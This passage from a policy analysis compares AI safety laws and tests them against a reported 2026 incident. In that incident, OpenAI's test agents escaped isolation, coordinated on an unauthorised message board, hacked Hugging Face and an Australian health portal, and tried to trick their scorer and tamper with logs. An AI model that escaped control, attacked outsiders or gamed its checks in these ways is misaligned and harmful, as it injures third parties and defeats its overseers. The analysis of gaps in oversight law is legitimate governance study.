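- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
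- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The pathogen model meets the first condition unless the information it gives is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. The definition does not cover the rejected applicant. It also excludes harm that accumulates slowly, because the deaths or losses must come from a single incident.

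Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, protects unreleased weights and manages the internal use of its models. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of internal use, normally every three months. California thus regulates internal deployment explicitly, whereas EU coverage depends on an argument about what counts as the market.

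SB 53 gives legal force to policies that companies had adopted voluntarily. A company that ignores its own threshold breaks the law. But the company still chooses the threshold, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less. The company can also relax its framework later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Employees who work on these risks are protected from retaliation if they report a danger or a violation, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to report internally. The incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary of incidents.

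### Deadlines for incidents

California gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports a 72-hour limit in New York. Illinois also allows 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California and Illinois require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

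The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If someone stole a pathogen model in March and used it in June, the theft alone would not have triggered a duty to report in March. A signatory to the EU Code would have had five days to report the same theft.

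A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to defeat its controls, even if no one is injured, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These reports provide valuable early warning, but they depend on the developer noticing the deception, which current oversight methods cannot guarantee.

### Audits and penalties

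*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. The group has a point, since SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside evaluators but does not require an audit. New York's legislators dropped an audit requirement that was in earlier drafts of the RAISE Act and lowered the act's fines.

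The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* brings back the audit, requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require this to happen on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Even with the audit requirement, the bill passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

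The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. If the developer of the pathogen model set a very high threshold for dangerous assistance and respected it, an honest auditor could report full compliance. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to American securities law, which requires companies to disclose what they are doing and leaves others to judge it. Still, an auditor would be well placed to notice if a developer promised tests and never ran them.

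California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and BillTrack50 lists the same amounts for New York. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. These fines will not deter a large developer by themselves, though a public finding that it lied about catastrophic risk could drive away customers and investors. Smaller developers have even less to fear in California, because its penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers.

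The disclosure rules in New York and Illinois are a stronger tool. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A similar rule takes effect in Illinois in January 2027. The statement identifies the company and its owners, so it is closer to a registration than a safety licence. But a legislature could later build on this procedure to make permission depend on test results.

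### Washington's voluntary measures

The federal government took a different approach in Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for designating "covered frontier models", whose developers may then give the government early access. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not directly mention testing, and gives no purpose for the access period beyond identifying which models are covered. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, while the institute that contains the government's main testing centre is only consulted. The government could receive the pathogen model 30 days early, but it would have no stated duty to look for the danger and no power under the order to delay the release if it found it.

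Three days later, President Trump signed a more forceful memorandum, which orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The strongest pressure on developers in these two documents is therefore to remove restrictions for one customer, the government, and these could include restrictions adopted for safety.

In September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to "self-police" through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company can drop the auditor without breaking any law. California's SB 53 might still give some of these promises legal weight, because it forbids materially false statements about how a developer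 manages catastrophic risk. A company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place could violate that law.

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California can already accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois would accept a federal substitute only if it also required independent audits. If Congress adopted the Californian model and overrode the state laws, Illinois's audit requirement, the only one in the three laws, would disappear.

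### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to foreign companies whose services affect the Korean market. Its safety duties apply to systems that meet a threshold of 10^26 operations, alongside other criteria. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and have a process for responding to safety incidents. These duties are broad, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a frontier developer. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

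China has no general AI statute. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, and providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but sets no compute threshold. Chinese regulators can therefore examine a service before it reaches the public, which American state regulators cannot do. But they have concentrated on prohibited content, and a review for political speech might not test the pathogen model's answers about viruses.

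### The six questions

| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | US federal measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Providers that place models with systemic risk on the EU market, wherever they are based | Frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | The same groups, for models developed, deployed or operated in the state | The same groups as California | No developer; companies choose to take part |
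| What triggers the duty? | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations | Training above 10^26 operations | Classified designation and the company's consent |
| At which stage does it apply? | Notification during development; full duties once on the market | By release, during internal use and after incidents | By release and after incidents; registration to develop | As in California, with yearly audits from 2028 | Up to 30 days before release |
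| What must the duty-holder do? | Test, reduce risks, secure the model and report incidents | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days | Publish a framework; report in 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus an independent audit | Offer access; under the accord, adopt controls and an auditor |
| Who checks, and with what consequence? | The Commission; withdrawal and fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The attorney general; up to $1 million per violation | The attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | An auditor and the attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Agencies with early access; no penalty |
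| What or whom does it leave out? | Most research before release; military and security systems; models kept out of the EU | Smaller training runs; most thefts and control failures without injury | Smaller training runs; academic research | Smaller training runs; most thefts and control failures without injury | Any company that declines |

The three states can act more easily against a company with offices and customers in the United States than against one that publishes its model from abroad. The EU has the same difficulty. If a developer in China published the weights of the pathogen model, the Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model from the European market, but it would struggle to collect the fine if the company had no assets in Europe.

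## One 2026 incident tested against each instrument

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to do so, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. A frontier model thus did harm before it reached any customer, which is when most of the instruments are weakest.

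### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. On 8 July some of the agents got online and looked for material that would help them pass the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI describes as commercially available, also took part.

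Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to investigate. A day later they linked the activity to the breach and told Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July.

There had been earlier warnings. In May an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. In late June staff looked into another alert and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, but the cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response.

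Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. The investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their account of the agents' behaviour is valuable, but they had no mandate to judge how the company handled the warnings in May and June.

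In the second case, agents breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government reportedly learned of it only months later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that a Californian lawsuit lists Australian government websites among the places where OpenAI's agents allegedly caused incidents. No court has tested that allegation. Hugging Face detected its own breach and heard from OpenAI within about a day of the internal alert, so the Australian case is the better test of whether anyone has to warn the victim.

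### The treaty and the voluntary texts

The Council of Europe's convention was not in force in July 2026. The United States had signed it but not ratified it, so its only duty under the treaty was not to defeat the treaty's purpose. None of the official responses to the incident relied on the convention.

If the convention had been in force and the United States had been a party, the main obstacle to applying it would have been its exemption for unreleased research systems. A test in which agents can reach strangers' private data arguably falls outside that exemption because it could interfere with human rights. That argument is much easier to make for a health insurance portal than for a set of code repositories. Even so, the United States could have chosen to address private companies through voluntary measures. The convention's duty to share information about serious effects of AI applies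 between parties, so it could have helped Australia only if both Australia and the United States had joined.

The OECD's Recommendation applied to the case, but only as a political commitment. It covers testing as well as use, and agents that defeat their developer's controls are clearly not "robust, secure and safe". The OECD's public incident monitor recorded the event, and its entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies it as an incident because the malfunction led directly to a cyberattack. The entry carries a warning that it is not an official view of the OECD or its members, and part of it is machine-written. It helps researchers count such events but places no obligations on OpenAI.

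The G7's code of conduct lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks a developer should evaluate before release. OpenAI was evaluating those capabilities in July when its agents escaped. The company filed another report on its practices under the code in the autumn, but nobody at the OECD compares such reports with the escape.

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance closed in Geneva on 7 July, the day before OpenAI's agents got online. Resolution 78/265 encourages governments to promote testing before deployment, which is what OpenAI was doing. The UN's scientific panel could write a brief about the incident, but it has no right to see the agents' records. Australia and the United States are both UN members, but neither UN resolution on AI would have required one to warn the other.

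OpenAI had also signed the Seoul commitments. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. The halt is consistent with its promise to stop work on a model whose severe risks it cannot control, but OpenAI describes it in its report as part of the response to the incident. Nobody outside the company had the authority to require it. The promise does not include telling a government about an accident. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September came too late for either case, and Australia would have no access to it.

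### The EU's disputed jurisdiction

Authorities have asked the most questions under the EU AI Act, although lawyers dispute whether it covers the incident. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act probably does not. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. On this reading, OpenAI had no clear duty to report an accident in an internal test of an unreleased model.

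An unnamed Commission official disagrees, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official accepts that the Act does not apply during testing, but says it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. This limit on the exemption is sensible, since there is less reason to leave research alone once it harms outsiders. However, Article 2(8) depends on when a company places a model on the market, and it is not clear that an escaped model has been placed there. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, but that phrase more naturally describes a planned trial than an accident.

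A narrower argument avoids most of this dispute. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion, and its agents ran code on one of Hugging Face's production machines and read protected data. If OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market by July, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it, and the incident duty in Article 55 could apply to its share of the attack. OpenAI could reply that these copies ran with reduced safeguards and were never available to customers. But the Act regulates the model, and companies could easily avoid the duty if switching off a safeguard meant that a model no longer counted as being on the market.

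At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests. On 29 August, four weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In one set, it asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. A separate set, unrelated to the incident, went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

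Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, repeats a report, which her outlet had not verified, that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had found their voluntary documents insufficient. On 9 October, according to the European Commission, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which occurred in Europe.

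ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, on why Brussels questioned the two companies again. She said that companies must always report incidents and that the Commission had received such reports, but it had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. When asked, she said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of this type to the AI Office.

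Her answer does not settle whether the law required a report on Hugging Face. OpenAI did file an incident report with the EU in another case, after its agents took over a German wiki. But nobody has explained which obligation it was meeting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A company may also report out of caution or to stay on good terms with a regulator. By mid-October the Commission had found no breach of the Act and imposed no penalty.

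### Why California's incident law did not apply

California's SB 53 had none of the problems that weakened the other instruments. It had been in force since January, it covers OpenAI, and it explicitly regulates the internal use of models. But according to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report.

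Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but more tentative view in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Because nobody was injured, the hack could only count as a critical safety incident under the category for a model that deceives its developer, and it had to meet every part of that definition.

Arnold and Llerena wrote that public reporting did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The METR investigation supplied some of that evidence a month later. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of its findings describes efforts over several days to trick the test's scoring program into accepting cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs. This evidence makes deception much easier to argue. It became public 16 days after Snow gave his assessment.

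The law excludes behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking skill on set exercises, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think it would be hardest to show that the incident reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the financial damage was limited and far below the scale of disaster the statute is concerned with. One can argue the opposite, because the statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe, and this attack succeeded. Snow's reading of the law is reasonable, but since the August reports it is no longer the only reasonable one.

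A mandatory report might have added little in any case. Arnold and Llerena point out that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and OpenAI's voluntary statement of 21 July already went further. New York's and Illinois's laws define these incidents in the same way, so they will be open to the same argument once they take effect, and they set a shorter reporting deadline.

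SB 53 also gave the state another possible source of information, the regular summaries of developers' internal-use assessments. But the developer decides what to assess, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that it may also set its own reasonable schedule for the summaries. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to assessments rewards companies for doing fewer assessments unless the law also sets a minimum.

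### The lawsuit and other American responses

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI anyway. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on general laws that California could also use against a polluter or a dishonest shop. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it.

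According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents on more than 80 occasions, 27 of which it had made public. IBTimes UK cautions that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. California wants a court order to end the alleged nuisance, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 occasions counted as one violation, each defendant would pay $200,000. A court might count violations differently, but the order would probably matter far more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

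OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. That complaint has some basis, since other developers have disclosed escapes too. It also points to a difficulty with relying on voluntary disclosure. Arnold and Llerena expect companies that volunteer information to be scrutinized more closely than those that don't, and a lawsuit that cites what OpenAI told investigators will not encourage others to be open. In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), a specialist named Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments knowing less. A reporting duty that applied to every developer would at least remove the advantage companies gain by keeping quiet.

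Alabama's attorney general also sent OpenAI a subpoena, weeks after 15 states told it to preserve its documents (The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says it did not release the main model, and much of the legal dispute under the EU AI Act depends on whether it did.

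Two US representatives introduced an AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, and would let federal officials intervene in an emergency. The bill would not have fixed OpenAI's failure to notice what its agents were doing in July, because OpenAI could already stop them and did so once it understood. It is more relevant to a later incident. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours before a person stepped in. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

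### The results

The table's column on official action describes what authorities did. The columns on coverage and gaps are interpretation, because no court has ruled on any of these instruments in this case.

| Instrument | Did it cover the Hugging Face incident? | What it asked for | What authorities did | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | No; not in force | Risk management and remedies, through national law | Nothing under the convention | Starting date, missing parties and the research exemption |
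| OECD Recommendation | Yes, as a political commitment | Safe and secure systems throughout their life | The OECD's monitor logged the incident | No binding duty |
| G7 code of conduct | Yes, as a voluntary promise by OpenAI | Testing and risk reduction before release | No action specific to the incident | No outside check |
| UN resolutions | Only in general terms | Governments should encourage testing | No action under the resolutions | No duty on developers |
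| Seoul commitments | Yes, as a voluntary promise by OpenAI | Stop if severe risks exceed the company's threshold | Nothing; OpenAI stopped using the model itself | The company judges its own compliance |
| EU AI Act | Disputed; strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol | Assess risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Information requests in August and November; no breach found by mid-October | Research exemption |
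| California SB 53 | The law applied to OpenAI, but the incident probably was not reportable | Report critical safety incidents in 15 days | A state official said the threshold was not met | Definition of harm |
| General Californian law | Yes, if the court agrees | No public nuisance, no unfair or deceptive practices | Lawsuit of 16 November | Applies only after the harm |

### Where the gaps come from

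Starting dates matter less than the table suggests. Even if the convention had been in force in July, the United States would still have been outside it. The EU's duties for the most capable models had already applied for almost a year, and only the power to enforce them was missing. The missing power delayed the formal requests by several weeks and leaves some doubt about whether the Commission could fine OpenAI for conduct before August.

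Gaps in membership explain why the convention did not apply, but they explain little about the other instruments. The United States and Australia both belong to the OECD and the UN, but neither membership obliged anyone to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal. Incident reports go to Brussels under the EU AI Act and to Sacramento under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed an agreement to protect it, so a warning could in principle pass from OpenAI to the Commission and then to Australia. A duty to notify whoever runs the affected system would be simpler and faster.

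Under the EU rules, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on the exemption for research. Without it, the AI Office would not need to argue about whether an escaped model has reached the market, and OpenAI would have known in July that it had to report. The strictest tests of a model's dangerous abilities nearly always take place before release, with safeguards off, so the exemption applies when an accident of this kind is most likely.

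In California the gap comes from the safety-based framing. The drafters wanted to prevent mass death, so they defined most reportable incidents by the injuries they cause. An attack that injured nobody therefore did not meet the reporting threshold, even though it revealed much about the risk of a worse one. Arnold and Llerena would base the threshold on how much the government could learn from a report, for example about an unexpected ability or a security failure. A company could send a brief notice first and a full account once it had contained the problem.

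The same framing left another gap in nearly every text. Safety-based instruments call for developers to test for dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft, but they contain much less about protecting everyone else from the tests. A rights-based drafter, who begins with the people affected, would be more likely to ask who owns the systems an escaped agent can reach and how those owners will find out. But the rights-based convention has its own research exemption, and its wording fits a patient whose records were exposed better than a company that lost some code.

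Küsters bases a remedy on aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft, without first establishing that the aircraft was on the market. The METR and Redwood team investigated the Hugging Face incident in a similar way, but OpenAI invited them and set the dates they could examine. A public investigator could have started with the warnings in May.

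## What the rights and safety framings each gain and lose

The Hugging Face breach exposed gaps in both rights-based and safety-based rules. These gaps arise partly because drafters build rights-based rules around a person with a claim and safety-based rules around what a model can do.

### Rights give someone a reason to enforce the rule

Rejected job applicants can help enforce a rule that protects them, because they have a reason to complain and don't have to wait for a regulator to act. If an applicant wins, a court can compensate her, and other employers learn from the judgment what the law forbids. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) finds that most regulation of AI risk lacks this kind of feedback, which liability for injuries provides.

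Rights also limit what a government may do in the name of safety. Suppose a government orders the developer of the pathogen model to scan every user's conversations and hand over the suspicious ones. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any restriction of a right must be proportionate and respect the essence of the right. A court could strike down an order that failed this test. The American state laws on frontier models have no equivalent because they regulate what developers do, not how governments use the models. The Council of Europe's convention would cover public authorities once it is in force, though its national security exemption would weaken the protection where people may need it most.

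A rights-based drafter is also more willing to ban a use outright. Kaminski argues that regulators who treat harms as risks usually try to fix a technology so that people can keep using it, and seldom consider whether anyone should use it at all. The AI Act does ban some uses, including systems that infer workers' emotions. But *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act still allows such systems for medical or security reasons, so even here lawmakers weighed workers' rights against the system's purpose.

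### A claim needs a victim and a cause

Many of the harms people fear from AI are hard to address through lawsuits. In Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, Kaminski explains that these harms tend to be systemic and large, that claimants may struggle to prove what caused them, and that some have not happened yet. All of this applies to the pathogen model. There is no victim before an epidemic, and afterwards a claimant would have to show that it would not have happened without the model's advice, even though the user also needed materials, equipment and luck.

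Compensation would not adequately deter the developer either. If an epidemic killed a million people and a court awarded only $100,000 for each death, the developer would owe $100 billion. Few companies could pay that, and a company that cannot pay for a disaster has too little financial reason to prevent it. The right to life might oblige governments to act before anyone died, as Druzin and colleagues argue, but they cite no court that has applied it to AI in this way.

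Rights law does have preventive tools. Article 27 of the AI Act will require most organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights beforehand. But this duty depends on a high-risk use. If a developer keeps the pathogen model in its laboratory, it may have no such use to assess and no identifiable group of people to consult. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues for basing AI regulation on forward-looking policy considerations instead of a rights framework, and a model nobody has used yet is a good example of why.

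Courts would also find it hard to balance the interests involved. Bajgar and Horenovsky write that a judge usually has to decide which rights are relevant, whether the conduct interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. Few rights are absolute, as the right not to be tortured is, so the third question usually means weighing one interest against another. A judge can weigh a documented rejection against an employer's wish to hire quickly. For the pathogen model, she would have to weigh the benefits of release against some chance of an epidemic that kills a million people. The case could depend on whether that chance is 1 in 1,000, which makes the expected number of deaths 1,000, or 1 in a million, which makes it one, and no witness could tell her which figure is right.

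Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach to risk. This approach would stop a judge from dismissing the risk of an epidemic because its probability is unknown, but she would still have to decide how much precaution was enough.

### Safety rules can apply before anyone is hurt

A safety-based drafter can write a duty that doesn't require a victim by tying it to a model's capability. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), Karnofsky described the general form of such duties as "if-then commitments". If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place. X might be the ability to guide novices through a pathogen-making step that they normally fail, and Y might be filters on the model's answers and stronger protection against theft.

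Karnofsky argues that people can prepare in this way without first agreeing whether catastrophe is imminent. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who doubts they will ever exist can accept the same rule, because apart from testing it requires little until a model reaches the threshold. The rule can also apply before a model has customers or anyone has complained, since a regulator with the power to stop a release can act on a test result, while a court normally has to wait for someone to sue.

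### The developer holds most of the evidence

An if-then rule works only if someone reliable determines whether its condition has been met. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have done little to assess whether companies follow the frameworks, and there are no standardised external audits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that regulators cannot verify safety claims, and proposes reducing responsible developers' liability in return for thorough documentation. The documentation would help, but reducing liability could leave injured people with less compensation than they can seek now.

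Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that choose their own method of measuring risk make a system look safer than it is. They point out that a probability is ambiguous until someone defines the event it refers to. Suppose each run of an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its test environment. The developer could truthfully report a risk of 0.01% per run. Over 1,200 independent runs, however, the chance of at least one escape is:

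1 − 0.9999^1,200 ≈ 11%

Both figures describe the same agents. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents shared a message board and many cooperated, so a calculation that assumed independent runs would also have been wrong.

Whether an 11% chance of escape is acceptable is a political decision. Kaminski worries that risk regulation can make such decisions look technical, and secrecy adds to the problem. Companies have good reasons to withhold some test results, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one. But Californians cannot read the summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to their state, so they cannot object to a risk that a company has accepted on their behalf.

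Safety-based laws also tend to leave victims without a remedy. If escaped agents exposed a patient's medical records, a fine for breaking a safety law would not compensate her. These laws also give less attention to harms that are hard to count. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the list of specified risks in the EU's Code of Practice makes almost no reference to fundamental rights. The critique in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies more widely to the AI Act. The Act is meant to protect a broad range of public values, but its enforceable core relies on product safety standards, which can miss dangers that come from the people and organisations around a system.

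Governments can also narrow "safety" to national security, as Britain and the United States did to some extent when they renamed their testing institutes. This is easy to do because the standard examples of catastrophic risk are weapons and cyberattacks, which security agencies already handle. An opinion piece in Undark suggests that warnings of extinction could lead American policymakers to conclude that they must not let China build the technology first. If only security agencies supervised a safety rule, a government could block a rival's pathogen model while exempting one built for its own army.

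### The dispute over present and future harms

Many critics also believe that talk of extinction diverts attention from people whom AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of Nature, who in 2023 wanted people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects similar views. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wants the focus to be on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also wanted to focus on current problems, though his company had an interest in avoiding rules for future models.

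*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* presents a version of this objection from the global South. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions why wealthy countries rank them first. It cites misinformation in Kenya as a harm that has already happened.

As Swoboda and colleagues set out the argument, its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second premise is that these effects distract from present harms. They find little evidence for either. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco. Attention to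 one danger does not have to reduce attention to another, and they cite evidence that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as concern about extinction rose. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the group is not entirely neutral.

Later events have also weakened part of their political evidence. They cite Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of a California bill on catastrophic risk as a sign that politicians were not preoccupied with future dangers. A year later he signed SB 53. New York and Illinois then passed similar laws, and the EU postponed its requirements for hiring systems. A critic could reasonably see this sequence as evidence of distraction, but the timing does not show that concern about catastrophe caused the postponement.

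Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

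Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how serious they would be. In the third experiment, which measured all three, participants thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones. They also rated immediate harms as much more likely, but about as serious.

The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, the perceived capability of AI to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which the perceived seriousness of immediate harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly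 missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make members of the public care less about bias or job losses, but it cannot show what happens in a legislature. The participants came from an online panel and responded to a single set of headlines, while a minister may hear the same warnings for years. Participants could also rate every danger as a strong concern, whereas politicians have limited time and money and may have to choose. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not settle whether it affects official agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

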